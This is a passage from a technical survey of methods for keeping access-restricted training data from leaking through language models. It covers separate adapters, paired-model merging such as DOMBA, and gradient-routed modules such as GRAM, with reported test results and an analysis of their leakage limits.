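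For very large numbers of domains, the paper proposes a faster method that first sorts the domains into clusters. The software recalculates the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains, but it forms the clusters from all domains, including forbidden ones. A change in a forbidden domain could therefore move a permitted one into another cluster and alter an answer, which the strict test doesn't allow. The slower method avoids this problem and adds no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains.

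They tested the design on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 50 Reddit forums as the security domains. For users with access to one forum, perplexity was 11.5% lower on average than with the public model alone, and for users with access to all 50, it was 38% lower. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the forums, with no separation, lowered it by 48%. On computer code from 79 repositories, the reductions were 44–62% with separation and about 75% without. The separated design therefore kept most, but not all, of the benefit of training on restricted data.

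The design added at most 1.9% to the response time, but only because three processors ran the three adapters in parallel. Merging the adapters' weights into one adapter would avoid the extra hardware, but it reduced the improvement on the Reddit data from 38% to 29%.

Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, also rule out training a router across protected domains. An adapter tends to react most strongly to text like its own training data, so their software picks the adapter with the strongest reaction, measured by the size of BAx.

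To make this fast, all the adapters share one random matrix A, which training never changes, so the software calculates z = Ax only once. It splits each B in advance into two matrices, Q and a much smaller R. Q doesn't affect the length of the result, so the software only has to compare the lengths of Rz. With 1,000 adapters, this takes about 64,000 calculations instead of 66 million. Some adapters give high scores to every input, so the software also adjusts each score using the average and spread of that adapter's scores on its own training data. None of these steps needs data from two domains at once.

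### Three ways to serve someone with several domains

Jayaraman and colleagues, most of whom work at Oracle, also define a system as enforcing access correctly if every response is relevant to the user's domains. A response is relevant if the model generates it with the weights belonging to those domains, plus any weights that belong to no domain.

Read literally, this definition would let someone with access to only one domain use an adapter trained on two, because the adapter's weights belong to both. The accompanying proof excludes this case by requiring that no other domain has affected the user's adapter. In terms of labels, an adapter needs the join of its training documents' labels, as a full model does.

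They propose three mechanisms:

- **Activate** trains one adapter per domain. If a user has several domains, the software runs all their adapters and averages the effects.
- **Merge** starts with the same adapters, but combines their weights in advance for each set of domains that some user has.
- **Union** trains a new adapter from the start on the pooled documents of each such set.

One test used SimpleQA, a set of about 5,100 short factual questions in ten subjects, and treated each subject as a domain. The table shows results for users with access to two subjects. The gap is the difference in the share of exactly correct answers between users with access to a question's subject and users without it.

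| Mechanism | What the software loads | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Two adapters | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Merge | One adapter, merged from two | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Union | One adapter, trained on both subjects | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Activate and Merge score low because adapters trained separately interfere with each other when the software combines them. Authorised users then get fewer correct answers, which shrinks the gap. With more than two domains, Activate's performance collapsed. The low scores don't mean that Activate and Merge leak more than Union, since all three keep forbidden adapters out of the calculation.

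Separation can also make a model worse at answering new questions, which these gaps don't show because they reflect answers the models had memorised from the training data. On new SimpleQA questions, Llama with a separate adapter for each subject gave the exact answer only 2% of the time, compared with 17% for a single adapter trained on everything. Each separate adapter was trained on only a fraction of an already small collection. On a much larger collection of news articles, the two approaches did about equally well.

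Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method based on activations, consider rigid separation of weights impractical because restricted knowledge and general ability are too entangled. This is a good objection to dividing up the weights of a finished model, but adapters avoid the problem by leaving general ability in the base model and training only new weights on each domain's data. However, two adapters must each learn anything useful that their domains share, and a small domain may not contain enough text to teach it.

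### What an audit can and can't show

A proof about the design doesn't rule out a programming error, so Jayaraman and colleagues also describe an audit. The auditor logs in as a user with one set of domains, S₁, and asks a question about them. The auditor then logs in as someone with a completely different set, S₂, asks the same question and compares the answers. Averaged over many questions, the difference is called the access advantage, and the system passes if

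average of [relevance(S₁) − relevance(S₂)] ≥ α,

where relevance measures how much the answer reveals about S₁, and α is a threshold the auditor chooses.

One version, the Utility Gap Index, compares the quality of the answers, as in the table above. The other, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. A simple attack checks how well the model predicts the text, since models usually do better on text they were trained on. If the attack can separate the active domain's training documents from another domain's, the auditor concludes that the right adapter is running.

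This simple attack scored 0.97–0.99 for Llama on four of the five collections when each user had access to one domain, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jayaraman and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all domains and put a phrase such as "use domain 1" before each question. The attacks then did little better than guessing, because the phrase had little effect on the model's answers.

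A high score shows that two adapters differ, but it doesn't prove that neither contains forbidden data. If a faulty script had added the Lindau plan to every adapter's training data, A's and B's adapters would both reveal the closure, but they would still get a high score because they differ in thousands of other ways. An average over all of B's questions also wouldn't change much if 1% of B's documents had accidentally been included in the training data for A's adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the index is only as good as the best available attack.

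A low utility gap can also be misleading. It was close to zero on PubMedQA, a collection of medical articles, although the adapters were just as separate as in the other tests. The researchers had created the PubMedQA domains by grouping similar articles from a single source, so an adapter for one group answered questions about another almost as well as questions about its own.

The engineers could test for noninterference more directly by replacing B's documents with different ones, retraining B's adapter and repeating A's questions with the same random settings. If even one of A's answers changes, something from B is reaching A's users.

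### How many adapters does an organisation need?

A user's permitted set can include or exclude each of n domains, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty sets. If users held every possible set, Union would need an adapter for each. Each domain belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets, so with ten domains the engineers would train 512 adapters on each document.

Most organisations need far fewer adapters, because they need one only for each set of permissions that somebody holds. The simplest case is a strict ladder of ranks, where anyone cleared for the third rank may also read the first two, so n ranks produce only n sets.

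| Number of domains | Possible sets | Sets on a ladder of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

Maria's organisation combines a short ladder with two parallel divisions. Its nine labels could form 511 sets, but a clearance always includes everything below it, so the clearances produce only nine sets and Union would need at most nine adapters. That number grows quickly if managers grant access to individual files or projects without following the labels.

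Jayaraman and colleagues use government clearance levels as their first example of why access control matters, but they acknowledge that their approach does not support a "deep hierarchy of domains with arbitrary overlaps". In its basic form, Activate assumes that each user has one domain. This works for parallel groups but not for ranked clearance levels, because anyone with a Secret clearance also needs the Confidential and Public material.

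A ladder needs adapters that include or build on the lower levels. Union can do this by training the Secret adapter on all three ranks. Alternatively, the engineers can train the Confidential adapter first, freeze it, and train the Secret one with it switched on. The weights for a Secret user are then

W₀ + (Confidential changes) + (Secret changes).

This is safe because everyone who may use the Secret adapter may also use the Confidential one, and training covers each document only once. The drawback, as with Palantir's training in stages, is that a change at a lower level can mean repeating the later stages. Jayaraman and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

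Their audit doesn't fit a ladder either, because it compares users with no domains in common, and on a ladder everyone may read the lowest rank. The auditor would have to ask only about material that one user may read and the other may not, such as Secret documents when comparing Jonas with Maria. Their audit did something similar for two collections that had only three domains, where any two pairs of domains have at least one in common.

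Tiwari and colleagues consider a separate adapter for each user prohibitively expensive when there are millions of users, and suggest differential privacy for that case.

### Removing data by removing an adapter

Separate adapters also help when an organisation loses the right to keep some data, because it can delete or retrain only the adapters trained on that data.

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested both access control and data removal in *AdapterSwap*. They treated 21 websites as separate domains and trained an adapter on each, using four base models. They then gave the model the first half of a training document and measured its perplexity on the second half.

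| Base model | With access | Without access | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The first two columns of figures are for the adapter that the router chose, and the last two are for the correct adapter. Predictions became much worse without access and after removal, as intended. The very low figures reflect how thoroughly the adapters had memorised their documents, which they were trained on ten times, rather than how useful the adapters would be for new questions.

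Retraining one adapter took as little as one-eightieth of the computation needed to fine-tune on the whole collection. Removing data takes even less computation when domains are smaller, but the router then has more adapters to choose from. It picked the right one 69–81% of the time, depending on the base model. Combining the three most likely adapters instead of using one raised Gemma's perplexity from 3.1 to 1,456.

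The router is also the weak point in AdapterSwap's security. Fleshman and colleagues fitted it to samples from every domain, then removed the forbidden adapters from its ranking. Tiwari and colleagues' argument implies that its choice among the permitted adapters can still reflect forbidden data. After a deletion, engineers should refit the router too.

*AC-LoRA*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, selects adapters without training a router. It stores each adapter with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of its training documents. The software selects permitted adapters whose documents resemble the question and weights their responses by that similarity. Papernotes' summary of the paper reports that the answers were at least as good as those from leading methods of mixing adapters. The embeddings come from restricted documents, so they need the same labels as the documents.

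Another variation gives people with lower clearance an edited version of the data instead of none. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes training "revealing" adapters on the original documents and "defended" ones on a version with sensitive details masked or with noise added. Training the adapters together is faster, but the paper recommends training them separately for isolation and auditing. Maria could use an adapter trained on A's Secret reports with the closures masked, but somebody would first have to declassify the masked text.

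### Larger parts from separate owners

Adapters are small, which limits how much they can learn. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger parts, called experts. It is designed for organisations that want to build a model together without showing each other their data.

It starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, unlike designs that include separate parts from the first training run. Each owner copies the model's feedforward layers, which contain most of its weights, and trains the copy, called an expert, on its own data. The original layers stay frozen beside the copy, and training sets how the work is divided between them. Because every expert is trained alongside the same public model, the experts can later work together even though no two were trained together. In a test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when they were trained without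 the public model beside them.

The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert. Each row starts as an average of embeddings of the owner's documents, and the owner then adjusts it using only its own data. An engineer assembles the full model by stacking the rows and adding the experts. Deleting an expert and its row removes that owner's data completely. In an experiment, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

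The largest version had eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which it used 20 billion for each token. Shi and colleagues trained it on public data and seven collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, that stood in for private data. It beat the best earlier method of combining separately trained models by about 10%. The researchers report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the average score across all the test categories rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%. The larger figure is presumably the average of the percentage gains on individual tests.

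The four-expert version of FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained without separating the data scored 46.3 with the same computing budget but half the data, and another scored 51.5 with all the data and twice the computation. Keeping the data apart did not make the model worse for the same computing budget, but an organisation that could pool all the data and pay for more training would still do better.

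The best FlexOlmo scores include an optional step that an organisation with strict rules should probably skip. After assembling the experts, the engineers tune all the router's rows together on public texts that resemble each owner's data. The choice of texts depends on the private collections, so a little information about one owner's data can affect how the router uses another's expert. Skipping the step lowered the eight-expert model's score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

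Owners who share an expert also have to consider what training data others could extract from it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from their mathematics collection and had each model continue the first 32 tokens of every document ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. It was 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on the data, because some openings had predictable continuations.

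The paper considers this level of leakage acceptable for some owners but recommends differentially private training for sensitive data. Its test counted near-copies but not paraphrases. An expert or adapter trained on Secret documents therefore needs the same protection as the documents. Anyone who copies the model file can load it on their own computer without a login check.

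## Can restricted data improve a shared model without being revealed?

Separate adapters keep the closure plan away from Maria, but each one learns only from its own group's documents. Much of what she would gain from other groups' files isn't secret. Thousands of e-mails from across the company would teach a model how the staff write a shift plan and what their abbreviations mean. When Segal and colleagues trained ten separate models, each on recipes for one type of dish, their perplexity on new recipes of the same types was 27.9. A single model trained on all the recipes did better, at 15.6.

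Their method, DOMBA (short for "double model balancing"), is designed to recover that lost learning. It trains two models on different groups' documents and makes a word likely only if both models give it a high probability. Both models will have learned the company's style, but only one should have learned about Lindau.

### Splitting the archive in two

The engineers split the access levels (sets of documents with the same permissions) into two halves and fine-tune a copy of a public model on each half. Suppose the first half contains all of division A's documents and the second contains all of division B's. If the software simply merged the two models, it would suppress anything specific to A, even for people who work in A.

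For each access level, the engineers therefore copy the model that was not trained on that level's documents and fine-tune the copy on them. For Maria, they fine-tune a copy of the second model on A's Confidential documents. Both models in her pair have then been trained on those documents, but only one has been trained on the closure plan, and only the other on B's files. The engineers can store the extra copies as adapters, which take up little space, but every answer requires running two models.

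### How the software merges two predictions

DOMBA takes the probability that a model gives to a token and divides it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all n tokens in the vocabulary, which is the nth root of their product:

r(t) = p(t) / (p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ))^(1/n).

This is the token's relative probability, which measures how likely the model is to produce that token compared with a typical one. A token's exposure is its relative probability in one model divided by its relative probability in another. A high exposure suggests that the first model has learned something the second hasn't.

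The software then combines the two relative probabilities with a min-bounded average, meaning one that never exceeds a fixed multiple λ of the smaller number:

f(x, y) ≤ λ × min(x, y).

The minimum qualifies, with λ = 1, and so does the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), with λ = 2. The ordinary average doesn't qualify, because the average of 1 and a million is about half a million. Finally, the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

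Segal and colleagues illustrate relative probability with two models that share a vocabulary of four tokens. The second model assigns the first token a much higher probability than the first model does, perhaps because the second has learned a secret.

| | First token | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, model 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability, model 2 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Relative probability, model 1 | 4.30 | 0.61 |
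| Relative probability, model 2 | 30.9 | 0.32 |
| Smaller of the two | 4.30 | 0.32 |
| Merged probability | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Taking the minimum of the original probabilities would have given the first token 0.96, almost as much as model 2 does. Model 2 gives the first token so much probability that very little is left for the others, and the minimum would use those low values. Dividing by the geometric mean partly corrects for this.

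The paper's main theorem limits the merged model's exposure over either of the two original models. For each token, take whichever is larger, r₁/r₂ or r₂/r₁, and let D be the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole vocabulary. Then for every token

exposure ≤ λ√D.

In the example, D is about 2.68, so with the minimum, no token's exposure exceeds 1.64. By a second theorem, no way of merging the models can guarantee a maximum exposure below √D. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, D should be small if the models disagree strongly about only a few of them.

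### A small exposure can still reveal a secret

Suppose Maria asks when Lindau will close, and the only possible next words are the twelve months. The model that was given the plan assigns March 89% and each other month 1%. The other model, which was not given it, assigns every month about 8%.

| Method | Probability of "March" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 49% |
| Minimum of the original probabilities | 43% |
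| DOMBA, with the minimum | 12% |
| The model that has not read the plan | 8% |

DOMBA does far better than the simpler methods, but March is still the most likely month, because each of the others gets 8%. An assistant that always writes the most likely word would answer "March" every time. If it chose at random according to the probabilities, it would usually name the wrong month, but Maria could still identify March by asking a few thousand times and counting the answers. The leak also grows with the first model's confidence. If that model gave each wrong month a probability of one in a million, the merged probability of March would be 22%.

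Small exposures can also build up over a passage, because the theorem limits each token separately. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, trained two models on separate sets of 3,000 mathematics abstracts until each could recite its set, then merged them word by word using a geometric average. In the worst 5% of cases from the first set, the merged model copied an average of about 342 characters in a row. Their own method copied 56, because it tracks the text so far and gives less weight to the model that has dominated it. DOMBA's minimum is stricter than a geometric average, but like that average, it doesn't track which model has dominated.

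This work on copyright follows *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which also merged two models trained on separate halves of the data. Its method could allow a few bits of leakage per answer because copying a book takes a lot of information. The paper notes that a leak of a few bits could be a serious breach of privacy. For example, identifying one month out of twelve takes fewer than four bits.

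Even for copyright, their guarantee has gaps. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) constructed models that satisfy it but let a user recover the whole training collection by asking many questions. A single question can recover a document if it singles that document out. If the model trained on the document gives every other answer zero probability, which ordinary models rarely do, the document is the only answer both models allow, and rescaling raises its probability to 1.

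The software could withhold an answer when the models disagree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that draws a complete answer from a randomly chosen model and compares how likely each model was to produce it. The more these probabilities differ, the more likely the software is to discard the answer and try again. After R failed attempts, it returns no answer. With this method, an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

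With one attempt, Maria would get no answer 81% of the time and "March" 8% of the time, no more often than from the model that hasn't read the plan. But "March" would make up 43% of the answers she did get, so if she kept asking, she would find the date sooner than with DOMBA. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leakage accumulates over repeated questions, and warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for the method to answer often.

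### Tests on film reviews and recipes

Segal and colleagues had no real access-controlled documents to test DOMBA on, so they used public text that falls into clear groups. One collection had 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each film as an access level and the actors' names as its secrets. The other had 10,829 recipes for ten types of dish, such as pizza, with each type's distinctive ingredients as secrets. They fine-tuned a 2018 OpenAI model with 117 million weights, choosing an old one so that its earlier training would have covered little about the films or recipes.

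In one security test, an attacker tried to tell real secrets from substitutes of the same kind by comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with the public model's. A score of 0.5 again means the attacker did no better than guessing.

| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
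| A separate model for each level | 27.9 | 54.2 | – | – |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA recovered about 90% of the predictive quality lost by training separate models. It also made secrets much harder to extract. The researchers planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each level's training data and checked how highly the models ranked it among phrases of the same length. The single model trained on all the recipes rated only about one in 23,000 phrases as more likely than the planted one, while DOMBA rated about one in seven as more likely.

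The DOMBA paper also measured exposure directly. The highest value was 4.69 for DOMBA and 13 billion when the models were merged with an ordinary average. But the attack on actors' names still did better than guessing. The model was also tiny by current standards, and larger models memorise more.

### When both halves contain the secret

DOMBA works only if no secret appears in both halves. Segal and colleagues describe this as a graph in which each access level is a point and a line joins any two levels that share a secret. The points must form at least two unconnected clusters, none of them too large. The researchers expect most organisations to meet this condition because their documents cover many topics, but leave checking it to future work.

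Film reviews fit this well, because reviews of one film rarely give away the plot of another. Maria's organisation doesn't fit it well, because Secret documents often restate Confidential ones. For example, the closure plan repeats figures from A's cost review. If those two labels were in different halves, both models could reveal the figures to anyone, including B's staff. All of A's ranks therefore have to stay in the same half.

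Joint projects then connect A to B. Lindau is B's only supplier of a part, so the two divisions might write a joint plan, labelled (Secret, {A, B}), to find another supplier before March. If that plan is in B's half, both models will give March a high probability, and so will the merged model, whether Maria or someone from B asks. Moving the plan to A's half would protect the date but could leak B's purchasing secrets in the same way.

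If such links connect all the restricted labels, the engineers have to put them all in one half. The other model then learns only from Public documents and those at the user's own level. Since the merged model can't differ much from either of its parts, it loses most of the benefit of the other groups' data. Leaving the joint papers out of the training data would help only if the engineers also found and removed every e-mail that mentions the same facts.

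People with several access rights, such as Jonas, are another difficulty. Segal and colleagues suggest combining models for them, but did not test this.

Abad and colleagues tested their two-model method with some stories in both halves. They measured the longest copied passages, averaged over the worst 5% of cases.

| Share of stories in both halves | Characters copied in a row |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26 |
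| 10% | 30 |
| 33% | 48 |
| 66% | 748 |

A small overlap did surprisingly little harm. But the test measured how much of a story the model copied, and a model can reveal a closure date by copying a single word. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee and that some copied passages could be long.

### Why PATE and SUBMIX didn't suit this use

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) proposed PATE, a way to protect private data by combining models, in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Many "teacher" models learn from separate parts of the data and vote on each answer. The software adds random noise to the vote counts and reports only the winning answer. A "student" model then learns from public examples that the teachers labelled this way. Users can query only the student, so they can't cause more leakage by asking more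 questions.

PATE's student recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, but it had only ten digits to choose from. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times per answer. Segal and colleagues rejected PATE for this reason and because it needs a suitable public dataset. PATE also needs many teachers, so that one teacher's vote hardly affects the result. Two divisions would provide only two teachers, and splitting A's files among more teachers would let several of them learn about the closure.

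*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) describes a method designed for text. It divides the private data into parts, splits each part in half and fine-tunes a model on each half. If a part's two models agree on the next token, the method relies mostly on them. If they disagree, one may have memorised something, so the method relies more on a public model. Each token uses up some of a fixed privacy budget, and once that runs out, the method uses only the public model.

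On Wikipedia text, SUBMIX lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 37.5 to 26.9, compared with 20.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. But that result was for a budget of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which Maria's colleagues would use up in a few questions. The researchers estimated that SUBMIX needs about eight times the usual computation and storage to be useful. It worked best with about 16 parts.

In Segal and colleagues' comparison, the attack scored 0.76 on SUBMIX for recipes and 0.80 for films, much worse than for DOMBA. They gave SUBMIX only two parts, which put it at a disadvantage. But more parts would have required more computation for every answer, and an organisation with two divisions can't make 16 parts without spreading the same secrets across several of them.

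A newer method makes such budgets last much longer. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) train 128 adapters on overlapping selections of the data, with each record in exactly half of the selections. The adapters vote on each token, and the software adds noise only where they disagree. The method kept 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning. Even after a million tokens, an attacker guessing whether a particular record was in the real training selection would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

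But the method hides which records the model learned from, not what they contain. When the researchers made adapters memorise a planted phrase, the system produced the phrase about equally often whether or not the real selection included it. Similarly, Maria might be unable to tell whether the Lindau closure plan was in the training data, but the assistant could still reveal that the factory will close in March.

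## Can one network contain parts that are switched on by permission?

A developer who trains a model from scratch can control which weights learn from which documents. One training run then produces a network with removable parts, and the software leaves out the parts a user isn't cleared for. Maria would get the shared part and a part for division A's Confidential documents. Jonas would get both, plus a part for the Secret documents. The shared part could learn from everyone's harmless text, which separate models can't do.

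The most thorough test of this idea so far is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), by Roland and colleagues, who were concerned more with dangerous subjects than with office secrets. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a developer might offer it only to trusted users. The safest way to do this is to train a separate model for each set of permissions, with the forbidden documents filtered out, but five sets of permissions require five training runs.

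### How GRAM trains the parts

Each layer of a language model contains a feedforward block. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds several much smaller blocks beside it, called auxiliary modules, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core block, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

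The label on each batch of training text determines which weights can change. The core here includes all the other shared weights, such as those that relate one word to another.

| Batch | Parts that process the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one random module | Those of every part that is on |
| Virology papers | The core and the virology module | The module's every time, the core's only some of the time |
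| Text without a label | The core and all the modules | All of them |

Switching on a random module during general training helps the core work well whether or not a module is on. Letting some batches of virology papers change the core improves its general ability, since the papers also teach scientific writing. After training, the operator sets each m according to the user's permissions.

### What the compute ratio measures

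Roland and colleagues compare each version of the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. They ask how much of the ordinary model's training it would take to predict a set of texts equally well:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to match this version) / (steps it needs to reach its own final score).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If a version without the virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A good version scores about 1 on permitted subjects and much less on forbidden ones, though not zero, because it still learns grammar and common words from general text.

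The smallest test used a model with 26 million weights, trained on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of these topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering, adapters trained on a frozen base model, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the score on forbidden topics after an attacker fine-tunes the model on 128 passages from each of those topics.

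| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Forbidden topics | Forbidden topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to matching the filtered models, including in how much an attacker could recover. MaxEnt hid the forbidden topics less well even before fine-tuning, which brought them back almost completely.

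GRAM was given a story that opened with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. It continued the story with a small alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and with Samuel finding tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. When the researchers increased the number of modules to 20, the general and permitted scores stayed at about 0.9, but the forbidden scores rose from about 0.65 to 0.74.

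### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic test used a network with 800 million weights. The data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

GRAM's results again matched those of filtering on general, permitted and forbidden text. GRAM needed the computation of one training run, while filtering needed five runs, one for each of the four restricted subjects and one with none of them. The saving in computation grows with the number of permission sets, and four modules allow 16 on/off combinations. Turning on the other three modules alongside the virology module hardly changed the virology score.

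Adapters on a frozen base model gave the same fivefold saving and scored about as well with one adapter on, but they generally performed worse when several were on together. This matters for people like Jonas, who need more than one part at once.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training text for the larger models. Larger models fell further behind on forbidden subjects, while performance on general and permitted text suffered little. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models at every size, except for an unexpectedly high virology score at 5 billion weights, which the researchers traced to a change in their training procedure. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes.

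Larger models also regained less from fine-tuning, partly because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, a shrinking fraction of the training text as models grow. The researchers expect an attacker with much more text to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model. They haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

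### When half the labels are missing

Filtering has to treat an unlabeled document as general text, so the model learns from it. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. With all the restricted modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on forbidden subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.99.

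A model can store what it learns from unlabelled virology papers in its virology module. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues noticed this effect in the earlier method that GRAM is based on, and called it absorption. Once labelled papers have made the module good at virology, it also helps to predict unlabelled ones. This leaves little error for the core to correct, so the core learns less from them.

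That earlier method, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tested on several kinds of network, separates using a weight from changing it. For an activation a, the software calculates

result = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the corrections that training sends back through the network. The result is always a, so the whole network helps with every prediction, but only the parts with m = 1 learn from the error. In one experiment, the researchers forced the learning for the word "California" into a single number in the model's activations. Related words such as "Sacramento" ended up tied to the same number, although nobody had routed them there.

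They also trained a small model on children's stories, sending what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they then deleted. When some of those stories lacked labels, this removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but the model also got worse at other stories. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the virology neurons damaged performance on ordinary text so badly that the researchers had to train the model further to repair it.

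Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by directly blocking changes to the weights. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, then removed the part meant for Spanish to measure how much the rest had learned from unlabelled Spanish text. About 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, but the remaining model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. This share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, all tiny by current standards.

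In a second test, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. When a standard unlearning method was used instead, the attacker needed only 13 million. The separation made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient.

Absorption may work less well for office secrets than for virology. Virology papers share a vocabulary that distinguishes them from other text, but an unlabelled e-mail about the Lindau closure may differ from other e-mails only in a place name and a month. That gives the network fewer cues for absorbing the e-mail into the Secret module.

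### Write-downs during training

GRAM has a weakness that doesn't show in average scores. In the 800-million-weight test, half of the restricted batches could change the core, which every user shares. If the restricted text were division A's Secret documents, each of those changes would be a write-down. The core would have been trained on the closure plan, and under the join rule its label would be (Secret, {A}).

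The engineers can prevent restricted batches from changing the core. In the story test, when none of these batches changed the core, GRAM scored 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on permitted topics and 0.69 on forbidden ones. When all of them changed it, the scores were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Letting more restricted batches change the core improves the model for everyone but makes the removal of forbidden topics less effective.

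Even forbidding them completely isn't enough for noninterference. When general text runs through a random module as well as the core, the core adjusts to whatever that module has learned from restricted text, so engineers would have to turn this off too. In another story test, turning it off left the core at 0.98 by itself but only 0.87 with a module on, because the two had never been trained together on general text. Roland and colleagues varied these settings separately, so it is unknown how much full separation would reduce performance.

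Adapters avoid both problems if the engineers finish training the base model on harmless text and freeze it before training any adapter. An organisation with complete and correct labels can therefore get stronger separation from adapters with the same amount of computation. GRAM is more useful to a developer who has too much data to label fully and wants to make a subject hard to learn from the model rather than protect a single sentence.

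### Removing a subject and removing a secret

A model can become much worse at virology and still reproduce one important fact about it. The compute ratio is calculated from the average error over thousands of passages, so it may not show whether the model can still produce a single word, such as a closing date. In the sentences that Roland and colleagues examined word by word, switching off the nuclear module raised errors mainly on specialist terms such as "fission" and "scission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. This is only limited evidence about whether a closing date would stay hidden, because "March" is an ordinary word and none of their tests planted a secret and then asked for it.

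In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the telephone numbers, e-mail addresses, birthplaces and driving licences of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods appeared to work when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks brought the details back. When the researchers applied a simple method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the same attacks.

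So engineers can make a particular fact removable if they control where the model learns it. Their control has to cover every document that contains the fact, as an experiment on Wikipedia illustrates. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion weights on about six million articles and made each article separately removable. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determined which 100 of the sinks it used. About 75,000 articles therefore used each sink, but two articles rarely shared more than a few.

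Training on an article can change the shared neurons, but so can training on every other article, which tends to overwrite a detail that appears only once. The article's own sinks suffer much less interference, so they learn the detail first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct.

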